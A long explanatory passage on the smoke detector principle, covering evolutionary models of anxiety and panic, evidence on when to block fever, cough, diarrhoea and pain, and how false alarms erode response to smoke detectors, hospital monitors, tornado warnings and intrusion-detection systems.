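A fox in the good environment that is convinced it is in the bad one will therefore abandon 41% of rabbits instead of 5%. After 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in the good environment thought they were probably in the bad one, while 4.5% made the opposite mistake. A fox can learn a little from the noises without digging, so the imbalance is smaller than before and no fox stays wrong forever.

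The foxes can become too anxious in two ways. Some meet a badger in a burrow that sounded fairly safe, which Meacham and Bergstrom compare to post-traumatic stress disorder. Others never meet a badger but happen to hear a run of noises more typical of the bad environment, and conclude that danger is hard to detect.

This account explains how a minority, the trapped foxes, can be harmed by their caution although nothing in their brains is broken. The smoke detector principle does not explain this, because it predicts false alarms that occur in everybody and are worth having. The account does not settle whether many human anxiety disorders begin this way. In the model, badgers never kill, the environment never changes, and fear never makes a bad outcome more likely, as it can for a student who is afraid of exams. The model also leaves out inherited differences in people's tendency to anxiety,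 to isolate the effect of luck.

### Exposure therapy

If avoidance preserves the fear, people should improve when they face what they avoid and find that it is safe. Exposure therapy has patients do this, and Meacham and Bergstrom say their model predicts its success. Randomised trials have repeatedly found that people with phobias improve more with exposure than without treatment. Nesse notes that a few sessions are usually enough for a simple phobia, but each must last many minutes or even hours because brief exposures don't work.

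The first fox model suggests why a single good experience may not be enough. Suppose someone forces a trapped fox in the good environment to dig one burrow. Three times in four it finds a rabbit, becomes less pessimistic and starts digging again by itself. But a third of these foxes later have another unlucky run and give up again, so the treatment has a lasting effect on only half of all trapped foxes. Forcing the fox to dig ten burrows in a row raises the share to about 90%. Short sessions may fail in people for a different reason, since a patient who leaves while still frightened may learn mainly that leaving brings relief.

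The success of exposure is good evidence that avoidance keeps a phobia going but, as Marks and Nesse point out, poor evidence about how the phobia began. Exposure could work equally well on a fear that came from bad luck, from genes or from watching a frightened parent. It also doesn't seem to erase the original fear, which can return after a long gap or in a new place. By contrast, the foxes in Meacham and Bergstrom's model hold one belief about the environment and apply it everywhere.

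Exposure helps only if the avoided situation is reasonably safe. In the bad environment, forcing a fox to dig would mostly get it injured, and it would end up as frightened as before.

### Other explanations of panic

The psychologist David Barlow distinguishes true alarms, which respond to real danger, from false alarms, which do not, and from learned alarms, which a person acquires by associating a panic attack with whatever came before it, often a bodily sensation. Someone who has had an attack may come to fear a racing heart, so that climbing the stairs can start another. In Barlow's account, a single false alarm is common and fairly harmless, and panic disorder develops in people who become anxious about having the next one.

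Barlow's account is compatible with Nesse's, but Nesse's loop lowers the threshold for panic in general, while Barlow's attaches panic to new cues. If Barlow is right, treatment should deliberately produce the feared sensations, for instance by having patients run on the spot or breathe fast, until the sensations no longer frighten them. Therapists do use this method for panic disorder. Under Nesse's proposal, preventing attacks by any means should help, because each attack lowers the threshold further.

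In 1993 the psychiatrist Donald Klein proposed that many panic attacks come from a separate suffocation alarm, which responds to rising carbon dioxide in the blood, among other cues, and is too sensitive in people with panic disorder. This would explain why patients often feel short of breath and why attacks can begin during sleep, when there is no outside threat to notice. Breathing air with added carbon dioxide also causes panic more often in patients than in healthy volunteers. But Barlow and his colleagues found that patients breathing the same mixture panicked much less when they believed they could turn down the gas, a belief that should not affect a simple chemical alarm.

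Klein's theory is compatible with the smoke detector principle. Suffocation kills within minutes, so a suffocation alarm ought to have a low threshold and sometimes go off unnecessarily. Klein claims that patients' thresholds are lower still. If he is right, many patients' panic is a false alarm about suffocation rather than about a predator, but the argument that a missed alarm does more harm than a false one still applies.

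A fourth possibility is that our surroundings have changed. Our ancestors met more predators and hostile strangers than most of us do, so a threshold that suited them may now be too low. Nesse adds that city dwellers with snake phobias almost never see a snake, and so never learn which ones are harmless. The mismatch between past and present surroundings also explains why so few people fear cars. But as Meacham and Bergstrom point out, a change that affects everyone should make everyone too anxious, so it doesn't explain why only some people have a disorder. It probably works together with the other causes, since modern life makes avoidance easy, and avoidance keeps people, like the fox, from learning that the danger is lower than they expect.

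### What would show that a threshold is wrong

Counting false alarms is not a practical way to tell whether a person's threshold is too low, because a well-set defence also gives mostly false alarms when danger is rare. In principle, the threshold is too low if the long-run share of false alarms is above 1−C/H, where C is the cost of a response and H is the harm it prevents. With Nesse's figures for panic, this limit is 99.9%. But to be 95% confident that someone had exceeded it, an observer would need to see about 3,000 attacks in a row without any real danger, which would take 58 years at one attack a week.

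The weakest cues that cause an attack are more informative. If someone panics at a cue that goes with danger one time in a million, the threshold is too low under any reasonable estimate of C and H, however many attacks the person has. To find the weakest cues, researchers would present cues of graded strength and record which ones cause a response. Carbon dioxide experiments come close to this because researchers can control the dose. But they would also need to know how often each carbon dioxide level accompanies real suffocation outside the laboratory, and nobody has measured that.

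Panic attacks that have no relation to any cue are a different fault from a low threshold. A low threshold catches more real dangers, but an alarm that fires at random is no more likely to go off near a lion than anywhere else. Such an alarm would be useful only if danger were so common that constant flight made sense. However, an attack that seems to come from nowhere may have a bodily cue that neither the patient nor the doctor has noticed.

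Researchers can also check whether the threshold changes when it should. A healthy defence becomes harder to trigger after many safe encounters and easier after real harm. If a person has faced the same lift or dog hundreds of times without escaping early and is as frightened as ever, the learning mechanism is probably faulty. If the fear fades after a few long exposures, the mechanism works but had too little evidence of safety. Both people have a threshold that is too low, but they need different treatment.

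The most direct test would be to change the threshold and measure the effects. Researchers could randomly assign anxious people to treatment and count injuries, missed illnesses and bad decisions as well as distress, work and friendships. If treated people did better overall, their old threshold was too low for their present lives, though not necessarily for their ancestors' lives. Trials of anxiety treatments usually measure symptoms, which are bound to improve if the treatment works at all. If a trial measured only symptoms, a treatment could look successful even if it stopped people from responding to real danger.

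Marks and Nesse warn against expecting a specific defect in every severe case. Thresholds for anxiety may vary as height does, through the small effects of many genes, so some people will be at the extreme without any defect. Brain scans of these people would show the anxiety system at work, and a researcher could easily mistake that activity for the cause of their anxiety. People at the extreme may still need treatment.

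### Depression

Some researchers extend the argument to depression. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* treats a depressive episode as an all-or-none defence against severely stressful events. In its simulation, agents live through 520 weeks of randomly varying stress, and some adjust their thresholds based on how many severe events they have met. This usually works well, but when four severe events all come in the first half of the simulation, these agents keep a low threshold and have many false alarms in the calm second half. This resembles how early adversity makes later depression more likely.

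Unlike the fox model, the simulation depends on the assumption that becoming depressed protects people from something. Running protects an impala in an obvious way, but researchers don't agree on how depression might protect people. They have proposed that it saves energy, signals defeat, or puts pressure on others to offer better terms. If depression averts little harm, no threshold makes it worthwhile, and calling episodes false alarms doesn't explain them.

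C is also much larger for depression than for panic. A panic attack is usually over within an hour, while a depressive episode can last for months. In the Norwegian study, people with depression alone had 37% higher odds of dying than people with neither condition, after all the adjustments, while those with anxiety alone had no higher odds. Depression may not account for the whole difference, but it is hard to assume that the response does little harm. To apply the principle, one would first have to show that people who become depressed after a serious loss later do better, in some respect that matters, than similar people who don't.

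## Deciding when a defence can safely be blocked

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 episodes of some defence are unnecessary and one saves the patient's life. Blocking a single episode then carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a death. A physician who blocks 500 episodes has a 61% chance of never seeing a death, in which case they will probably conclude that blocking is safe.

Nesse favours relieving symptoms like the fever and aches of a cold, but warns that many safe prescriptions don't guarantee that the next will be safe. A cough suppressant may have caused no trouble in hundreds of other cases, but a patient who has just had surgery may need to cough to clear the lungs.

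### The clinician's illusion

Physicians easily mistake a defence for the disease itself, an error called the clinician's illusion, because blocking the defence nearly always brings quick relief, while harm is rare and seems to have another cause. If codeine suppresses a cough and the patient develops pneumonia, the pneumonia can look like a complication of the original illness. Nesse thinks that most clinicians know cough is useful, but fewer recognise fever as a defence, and many see no use in anxiety or sadness.

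A response may be worth blocking even if it is a defence. In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood, and the kidneys respond as they would to dehydration, by retaining fluid. That response suited our ancestors, who were far more likely to be short of water than to have a failing heart, but it makes heart failure worse, so physicians are right to block it with diuretics.

### Four questions to ask first

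A physician can turn the impala's rule around. If q is the probability of danger and e is the fraction of the harm that the defence prevents, blocking makes sense when

q < C/(eH)

Each quantity now describes one patient on one occasion. C is everything the patient would be spared, misery included, minus any harm the drug does. To judge the other side of the comparison, the physician can ask:

1. Is the danger present now?
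2. Would another defence or a treatment prevent the harm anyway?
3. What is the worst that could happen?
4. Can someone watch the patient and stop the drug in time?

Physicians often know things the body can't detect. Seasickness makes people vomit although they have swallowed no poison, so q is close to zero. Chemotherapy drugs are poisonous, but they usually enter through a vein, so vomiting can't remove them. In that case e is zero, and blocking the response is safe even though the danger is real.

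Other protection can change whether a physician should block a defence. Suppose H is 1,000 times C and the chance of danger is 1%. If the defence would prevent all the harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above a threshold of 0.1%, so the physician should not block it. If an antibiotic already prevents 95% of that harm, the defence can prevent only the remaining 5%. The threshold then rises to 2%, and the physician should block the defence.

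Monitoring the patient helps if problems develop slowly enough to be reversed and the drug doesn't hide them. A drug that lowers a fever, for example, also removes one of the signs that an infection is getting worse.

### What a clean record can rule out

If blocking a defence harms a fraction r of patients, the chance of seeing no harm among n patients is (1−r)^n. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a physician who has seen no harm in n patients can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. After treating 300 patients without harm, a physician can rule out a harm that affects more than about 1 patient in 100. Ruling out a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients, and few physicians have prescribed one drug for one purpose that often and followed up every patient.

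The calculation also assumes that the next patient resembles the earlier ones. We can learn very little about someone recovering from chest surgery by studying three thousand people with colds, and studying more people with colds would not help.

Rare harms can go unnoticed for a long time even when millions of people take a drug. Parents and physicians gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome. *Antipyretic Use in Noncritically Ill Patients With Fever* (Mehmood, Al-Baldawi and colleagues, 2024) describes the syndrome as a rare but catastrophic failure of the liver and brain. Researchers found the link by starting with affected children and comparing the medicines they had taken with those taken by similar healthy children. For very rare harms, this method is usually more practical than a trial.

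The 3/n rule works only for harms that would hardly ever happen otherwise. If about 23% of patients die anyway, as in the fever trials below, a trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting 10 extra deaths per 1,000.

### Trials of fever treatment in hospital

The experiments on lizards, fish and mice suggest that suppressing a fever could cause deaths. Holgersson, Ceric and colleagues (2022), in *Fever therapy in febrile adults*, looked for this effect in people by pooling 16 randomised trials with 2,415 hospital patients, most of them critically ill. Some trials used drugs such as paracetamol (acetaminophen) or ibuprofen, some used physical cooling, and some used both.

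Of the patients who received fever treatment, 23.0% died, compared with 22.6% of the others. The risk ratio was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.19). Applied to the 22.6% death rate, that interval runs from 23 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 43 more. Holgersson and colleagues could rule out a 22% reduction in deaths from treating fever. They rated the certainty of this evidence as high, although they also judged it to be at high risk of bias.

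The largest of these trials, *Acetaminophen for Fever in Critically Ill Patients with Suspected Infection*, found almost no difference in deaths. By day 90, 55 of 345 patients on the drug had died, compared with 57 of 344 on a placebo.

The evidence is thinner for sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Zhang (2015), in *Antipyretic Therapy in Critically Ill Patients with Established Sepsis*, combined six trials and found an odds ratio for death of 1.02 (interval 0.50 to 2.05). The trials included 819 patients, but Zhang calculated that a firm answer required 2,582.

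Shime, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, weakly recommend against fever-reducing treatment. They estimated 43 more deaths per 1,000 with treatment, based on four trials with 1,236 patients, but the plausible range ran from 48 fewer to 174 more. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) also suggest against lowering fever to improve outcomes, based on very low-certainty evidence. They make exceptions for relieving pain and other symptoms, for neurocritical care and for patients who have had a cardiac arrest.

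Neither recommendation depends on believing that fever protects people. A treatment with some side effects and no demonstrated effect on survival isn't worth giving to improve survival, but it may still be worth giving to a patient who feels wretched.

### Why the trials don't settle whether fever protects people

These results count equally against the view that fever is a major cause of death in intensive care and the view that lowering it there is very dangerous. They don't rule out a modest benefit or harm from lowering it.

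The trials also tested a weak intervention. Tilanus and Villamil (2025), in *Fever in Sepsis Revisited*, cite two meta-analyses in which treatment lowered patients' temperatures by only about 0.4 °C on average, a fifth of a two-degree fever. In Nesse's model of a graded defence, cutting the response by a fifth from its optimum raises the combined harm from the threat and the defence by about 2%, while removing the response entirely raises it more than twentyfold. Because small changes near the optimum matter little, a trial that lowers fever slightly should find almost no effect whether fever is well regulated or useless.

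Some comparison groups were also treated. In a trial of ibuprofen for sepsis, patients on placebo received more acetaminophen than those on ibuprofen. Obeidalla, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Acetaminophen and Clinical Outcomes in Sepsis*, suggest that this may have masked a benefit from either drug. Acetaminophen may also protect septic patients through chemical effects unrelated to temperature, so even a clear result for the drug would not show whether fever helps or harms them. About a fifth of the patients in the pooled analysis had fevers without an infection, so their fevers could not have been helping to fight one.

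Physical cooling lowers temperature further, but trials of it have had conflicting results. Tilanus and Villamil describe one in which Frédérique Schortgen and colleagues cooled patients with septic shock to 36.5–37 °C for 48 hours. Fewer of the cooled patients had died by day 14. In the figures that Holgersson and colleagues used, however, 43 of 101 cooled patients and 48 of 99 others died, a difference that could easily be chance. In a smaller trial by Yang and colleagues, more of the treated patients died, 21 of 34 compared with 8 of 31 controls.

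Two further trials cooled patients to below normal body temperature, one in meningitis and one in septic shock. According to *Let fever do its job*, the researchers stopped both early because more of the cooled patients were dying. This is good evidence against making infected patients abnormally cold, but it doesn't show that the fever was helping them.

Intensive care may also replace much of what fever does. These patients had drugs and machines that our ancestors lacked, so fever could have been vital for most of human history and yet add little in a modern hospital. But fever may still help the drugs work. Tilanus and Villamil report laboratory work on 432 strains of bacteria in which antibiotics, especially penicillins, worked at much lower concentrations at 41.5 °C than at 35 °C. Because 35 °C is well below normal body temperature, the comparison exaggerates the effect of a fever.

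Tilanus and Villamil conclude that physicians should usually let septic patients run a fever of 38 to 40 °C. They rely heavily on observational studies, in which infected patients with higher temperatures died less often and septic patients who received fever-reducing drugs died more often. Both patterns could arise even if fever has no benefit, because frail patients often can't raise much of a fever and physicians may give more drugs to patients who look worse. The observational findings are also inconsistent. In *Early acetaminophen use is associated with the reduced mortality risk*, Huang, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied patients whose sepsis had affected the brain and found fewer deaths among those who received acetaminophen early.

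A larger French trial, SEPSISCOOL II, is testing whether ventilated patients with septic shock do better when they are cooled externally to a normal temperature or when their fever is left alone. *Protocol for fever control using external cooling in mechanically ventilated patients* (Guénégou-Arnoux, Murris and colleagues) describes the effect of fever treatment on survival as undetermined. The trial plans to enrol 820 patients at 33 sites, according to FindATrial's *Controlling fever in patients with septic shock using external cooling*, and was still recruiting in August 2026, according to DataLookout's *Fever Control Using External Cooling in Mechanically Ventilated Patients With Septic Shock*.

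The trial should test the question much better than the drug trials did, because cooling to normal removes the whole fever. But if about 40% of the patients die, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points. It could easily miss an effect as large as the Japanese estimate of 43 deaths per 1,000, or 4.3 percentage points.

### Fever outside intensive care

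Most people who take medicine for a fever are at home with a minor infection, and the hospital trials have little bearing on them. Mehmood and colleagues describe a trial in which children with chickenpox took either acetaminophen or a placebo. The children on acetaminophen took longer to form scabs over all their spots, a delay Nesse calls slight, and the drug didn't clearly make them feel better.

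In another trial, researchers put a cold virus into the noses of 60 healthy volunteers. Those who took aspirin or acetaminophen made fewer antibodies against the virus, and their illness seemed to last longer, although that difference was not statistically significant. In a retrospective study of 120 deliberately infected volunteers, influenza and *Shigella* (a bacterium that causes dysentery) lasted longer in those who took fever-reducing drugs. The researchers had not assigned the drugs at random, and the people who felt worst probably took the most.

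If these delays are real, they are a minor drawback for many adults. Volunteers with sandfly fever, a viral illness, kept up their performance at work when they were treated for their symptoms, even when the treatment didn't completely relieve the fever. For a healthy person with a cold, H is small, and being able to work or sleep may be worth an extra day of sniffles.

### Diarrhoea and cough

Physicians have long warned against stopping diarrhoea in people with *Shigella*. Nesse cites a 1973 study by Herbert DuPont and Richard Hornick, who tested Lomotil, a drug that slows the gut. According to Nesse and Williams in *Why We Get Sick*, patients who took such drugs stayed feverish about twice as long. Five of the six patients on Lomotil still had the bacterium in their stools, compared with two of the six who did not take it. With so few patients, a gap at least that large in the same direction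 would occur about one time in eight if the drug had no effect on clearing the bacterium. The result justified caution but only weakly supports a permanent rule.

Whether a defence can safely be blocked also depends on what other treatment the patient receives. In a 1993 trial in Thailand, Gerald Murphy and colleagues gave the antibiotic ciprofloxacin to adults with dysentery, and gave half of them loperamide, which slows the gut. Among those with *Shigella* or a similar bacterium, loperamide cut the median duration of diarrhoea from 42 hours to 19 without prolonging fever. Presumably the patients no longer needed diarrhoea to clear the infection because the antibiotic was clearing it.

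That reassurance doesn't apply to small children. In 2007 Su-Ting Li and colleagues pooled trials of loperamide for children with acute diarrhoea. Eight of 927 children on the drug had serious problems (a paralysed gut, lethargy or death), compared with none of 764 on a placebo. All eight were under three years old. At that rate, a physician who treated 100 children with the drug would have about a 42% chance of seeing no such case. Some of this harm probably came from the drug's own effects rather than from the loss of diarrhoea, but both kinds of harm matter when a physician decides whether to prescribe it.

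The safety record of cough medicines is weak evidence that coughing can safely be blocked, because some of these medicines barely suppress it. In 1992 Ronald Eccles and colleagues found codeine no better than a placebo for people coughing with colds.

The danger of suppressing coughing is much clearer after chest or abdominal surgery. Anaesthesia and shallow breathing let mucus collect in the lungs, and coughing is one of the main ways to clear it, but patients avoid coughing because it hurts. Hospitals therefore treat the pain partly so that patients can cough, blocking one defence (pain) to preserve another. Opioids can relieve the pain but also suppress coughing and breathing, so the choice of painkiller and dose matters. Physiotherapy can replace some of the lost coughing if staff notice in time that the patient isn't clearing the mucus.

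### Living without pain

People who can't feel pain show what happens when a defence is blocked permanently. In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues traced one inherited form of the condition to a single gene. Their work began with a boy in Pakistan who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about 14 after jumping from the roof of a house.

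People can also lose the sense of pain later in life. Nesse and Schulkin describe patients with syphilis whose joints break down because the disease has destroyed their pain pathways. Some people with leprosy lose so much feeling that cigarettes burn their fingers to the bone. These cases are useful evidence because the patients could feel pain before they fell ill, although leprosy and syphilis can damage tissue in other ways too.

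Taking painkillers for a few days can still be safe. If 1 in 1,000 episodes of pain is essential, blocking one episode carries a 0.1% risk of removing an essential one, but blocking 1,000 carries a 63% risk of removing at least one. A patient with a broken leg also knows about the injury and has a cast to keep the leg still, so the patient depends less on pain to protect it.

Long-term treatment falls between these extremes. Nesse and Schulkin report that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints and get worse faster. The drugs may let them put too much weight on a damaged joint, but people whose joints are already deteriorating faster may also take more of the drugs. A trial could separate the two explanations by assigning the drugs at random and measuring joint damage as well as pain.

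## Allowing for people who stop heeding alarms

An impala runs when its nervous system sounds the alarm, but when a smoke detector goes off, someone has to check for a fire. After too many false alarms from toast, that person can take out the battery.

In the basic rule, C covers only the immediate loss from a false alarm, which for a smoke detector might be two minutes spent fanning away smoke. If false alarms make people less likely to act on real ones, C should also include some of H.

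Write δ for the amount by which one false alarm lowers the chance that people act on a later one, and n for the number of real dangers they can expect before the effect wears off. A false alarm then costs C + δnH. If danger is improbable on any one occasion, sounding the alarm is worthwhile when its probability, q, satisfies

q > C/H + δn

Once the rule allows for people who stop heeding alarms, the threshold can't fall below δn, whereas under the basic rule a large enough H justifies an alarm on almost any evidence. Suppose each nuisance alarm makes a household 2 percentage points less likely to have a working detector for the next year, and 3% of households have a fire each year. Then δn is 0.0006, and a detector that goes off when the chance of fire is below about 1 in 1,700 does more harm than good, however deadly fires are. The 2-point figure is invented, but real detectors give some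 idea of the size of the effect.

### Disabled smoke detectors

For the *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), commissioned by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, interviewers visited 1,060 households and tested the alarms in most of them. Of the households with smoke alarms, 42% said one had gone off in the past year when there was no fire, and 77% of those blamed cooking. Only 3% had had a fire. An estimated 16% of all households had no working alarm, and nearly all of these owned alarms that didn't work.

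It is harder to say how often nuisance alarms are the reason. In 1995 CPSC estimated that 16 million American homes had detectors that would not work in a fire, mainly because people forgot to replace the batteries or disconnected ones that gave false alarms. In the newer survey, 85 households thought that some of their smoke alarms weren't working, and 27% of these had disabled one on purpose. But of the 12 that had disconnected an alarm, four called it a nuisance and five said it no longer worked. These numbers are small, and people may not like to admit to a visiting interviewer that they disabled an alarm.

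In *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, Ahrens (2019) analysed fires reported to American fire departments from 2012 to 2016. When an alarm failed in a fire large enough to set it off, the battery was missing or disconnected in 43% of cases and dead in another 25%. About 440 people a year died in fires where an alarm failed. Firefighters can see that a battery is missing, but they usually can't tell why someone removed it.

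Experiments that compare two kinds of detector give better evidence. Ionisation alarms react quickly to small particles, which come from both flaming fires and frying pans. Photoelectric alarms react faster to smouldering fires and less to cooking. In *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (2008), Mueller, Alter and colleagues gave 761 households in Washington State one type or the other. Nine months later, 20% of the ionisation alarms were not working, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. The most common reason for both types was a disconnected or missing battery.

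*Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* describes a similar comparison between ionisation alarms in two villages and photoelectric alarms in two others. The ionisation alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms, and after six months residents had disconnected 19% of them, compared with 4% of the photoelectric alarms. With only four villages, some of that gap could come from differences between the villages.

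The longest trial found a smaller effect. In *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, Yang, Jones and colleagues followed 628 homes in rural Iowa for 42 months. At the end, 80% of the ionisation alarms nearest the kitchen still worked, compared with 86% of the photoelectric ones. The odds that an alarm still worked were about half as high if it had given a nuisance alarm in the past year. For example, if 85% of alarms with no recent nuisance alarm still work, halving the odds lowers the figure to 74%.

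Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two types mainly to nuisance alarms, but in their own analysis, adjusting for reported nuisance alarms shrank the effect of alarm type by only about 15%. Nuisance alarms probably contribute more than this, because the study asked only about the past year, and an alarm that had no battery during that year would have had none to report. Long-life batteries made at least as much difference as the type of alarm, with 87% of lithium-powered alarms still working compared with 79% of the rest.

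Some alarms that people count as false are also useful. In a 2010 poll that Ahrens reports, 63% of people whose alarm had sounded in the past year said normal cooking, smoking or steam had set it off the last time, and 5% said it had alerted them to a real fire. But 22% said it had warned them of something that could have become one.

### The hamburger test

Raising a detector's threshold can stop cooking from setting it off, but it also makes the detector slower to respond to real fires. American standards now try to prevent that. NEMA, a trade association of electrical manufacturers, reports in *New Tests for Smoke Alarms and Detectors* (2018) that the 2013 fire alarm code required any alarm between 6 and 20 feet from a cooker to resist normal cooking smoke. The requirement's start date was postponed from 2016 to 2022, partly because nobody had yet developed a suitable test.

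The test is now part of UL 217, the manufacturing standard for smoke alarms, in an edition that took effect in mid-2024. A laboratory broils two hamburger patties 10 feet from the alarm, which must stay silent. The same edition added tests with smouldering and flaming polyurethane foam, which fills many modern sofas. Heizman and Michael explain in *UL 217, Standard for Smoke Alarms Published with New Technical Requirements* that the next edition added a flaming-foam test immediately after the hamburger test, to check that the alarm can distinguish the two. The standard now covers both false alarms and missed fires, unlike the cockpit-warning specifications that Swets and colleagues described.

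Heizman and Michael, who work for an alarm maker and a testing company, say the standard will reduce nuisance alarms, but so far it doesn't seem to have. *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires* describes tests in which researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cooked bacon, toast and grilled cheese under a row of alarms. The new models went off about as often as the old ones. They should be better at detecting fires, though, since none of the 45 older alarms that NIST tested in 2016 could have passed the new standard. In signal detection terms, d′ has gone up, and the whole improvement has gone into catching more fires. People who disconnect alarms because cooking sets them off therefore have the same reason to disconnect the new ones.

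Moving the alarm may help more. In the CPSC survey, 53% of the smoke alarms nearest the kitchen were within 10 feet of the stovetop, closer than recommended.

### Whether false alarms always reduce response

In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton told students that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms they heard would be true. About 90% of the students answered roughly that share of the alarms. This is called probability matching. It is a poor strategy because a student who can't tell true alarms from false ones does best by answering all of them or none.

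Alarms are far more common in hospitals than in kitchens. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites estimates that 86 to 99.5% of bedside monitor alarms are false and that intensive care nurses face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3% of alarms were false. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as false. An alarm can be correct and still need no action, for example when a patient's oxygen dips for a few seconds and recovers. Walking to the bedside for such an alarm wastes a nurse's time as much as responding to a false alarm caused by a loose wire.

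In a study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital for about 210 hours. Only 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward needed any action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had received more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. *Alarm fatigue*, the loss of responsiveness that comes with too many alarms, could explain the delay. But a patient who sets off many alarms may also keep the nurse busy, and a nurse who has just checked a child may have good reason not to hurry back.

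Air traffic controllers seem to cope better. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. False alerts may do so little damage there because controllers already have the aircraft on a screen and can judge an alert in seconds, which a nurse in another room can't do.

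The evidence on tornado warnings is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes, they found that expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and injuries 14 to 32% higher where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents didn't know the share, and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. An earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues, however, found that people took less protective action in counties with more false warnings.

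Casualties are a better measure than what people say they do, but places with many false warnings may differ from other places in ways the adjustments missed. It seems safe to conclude that false alarms can make people less likely to respond, sometimes with fatal results, and that the size of the effect has to be measured in each setting. People who can check an alarm quickly probably lose less trust in it.

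### Trusting silence

People can also trust an alarm system too much when it is quiet. The researcher Joachim Meyer calls acting on an alarm *compliance* and carrying on as normal when there is no alarm *reliance*. Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley studied both with 32 students in a flight simulation. An aid that missed problems seemed to affect only reliance, as one would expect, but one that gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more.

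Many households rely on their alarms too much. In the CPSC survey, 84% of households believed that all their alarms were working, but tests found a fault in 16% of those households. A third of households with smoke alarms never test them. If a working detector misses 1% of fires and 16% of detectors are dead, the overall chance of a miss is about 17%. A family can't hear the problem, because a working detector is also silent when there is no fire. Manufacturers therefore make detectors chirp when the battery is low, but Ahrens points out that even people who care about fire safety may disable an alarm that starts chirping in the middle of the night.

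### An illustration

Here are two invented detectors:

| | Sensitive | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers detected | 99% | 85% |
| Alarms that people heed | 50% | 95% |
| Dangers stopped | 49.5% | 81% |

The sensitive detector is better only if people heed at least 82% of its alarms. The two detectors could be the same device set to different thresholds. With a d′ of 3, a threshold that detects 99% of dangers gives a false-alarm rate of 25%, while one that detects 85% gives a rate of 2.5%.

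The comparison assumes that people notice no dangers by themselves. If users of the selective detector trust its silence and stop looking, while users of the sensitive one keep watch, the sensitive detector performs better once its users notice 62% of the dangers they would otherwise have missed. An air traffic controller might notice that many, but a sleeping household probably would not.

The best threshold can be very different from the one the basic rule gives when people's responses depend on how often the alarm is right. Suppose that d′ is 3, danger accounts for 10% of cues, H is 1,000 times C, and the share of alarms people answer matches the share that are true, as it did for Bliss's students. The basic rule gives a criterion of −0.07, which detects 99.9% of dangers. But only 17% of the alarms are true, so people answer 17% of them and the system stops 17% of dangers. Raising the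 criterion to about 2.1 lowers detection to 82%, but people now answer 84% of alarms and the system stops 68% of dangers, about the most it can.

### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

False alarms are an even bigger problem when danger is very rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that looks for break-ins in a network's activity records. He supposed that the network produces a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, and that each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 comes from an attack.

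| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 100% | 0.001% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 14 | 10 | 58% |

Raising the hit rate from 70% to 100% hardly changes how believable an alert is, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold makes an unusable system usable. A detector that already catches 70% of attack records can improve its hit rate by a factor of at most 1.4, while false-alarm rates can differ between detectors by a factor of thousands. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in intrusion detection, and that the rate required may be unattainable in some cases.

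A 2% share of true alerts isn't necessarily too low by the basic rule. If a break-in does 1,000 times as much harm as an investigation, an alert is worth investigating when it has more than a 0.1% chance of being true. But investigating 1,000 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours of work a day, and few organisations have the staff. Analysts who can't keep up have to ignore some alerts, and some of those may be true.

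The numbers also depend on counting records separately, but an analyst can catch an intrusion by detecting just one of its ten records. If a detector catches each record independently 70% of the time, it will almost never miss all ten, so it could use a much higher threshold and still catch nearly every attack. In practice, though, records from the same attack tend to be similar, so a detector that misses the first may well miss the rest.

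### Remedies

**Graded alerts.** Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose software warned prescribers about dangerous combinations of drugs. One hospital showed every warning in the same way, and its prescribers accepted 10% of them. The other sorted warnings by severity, and its prescribers accepted 29%, including all of the most severe, which the software didn't let anyone override. With only two hospitals, other differences between them could also have contributed to the higher rate.

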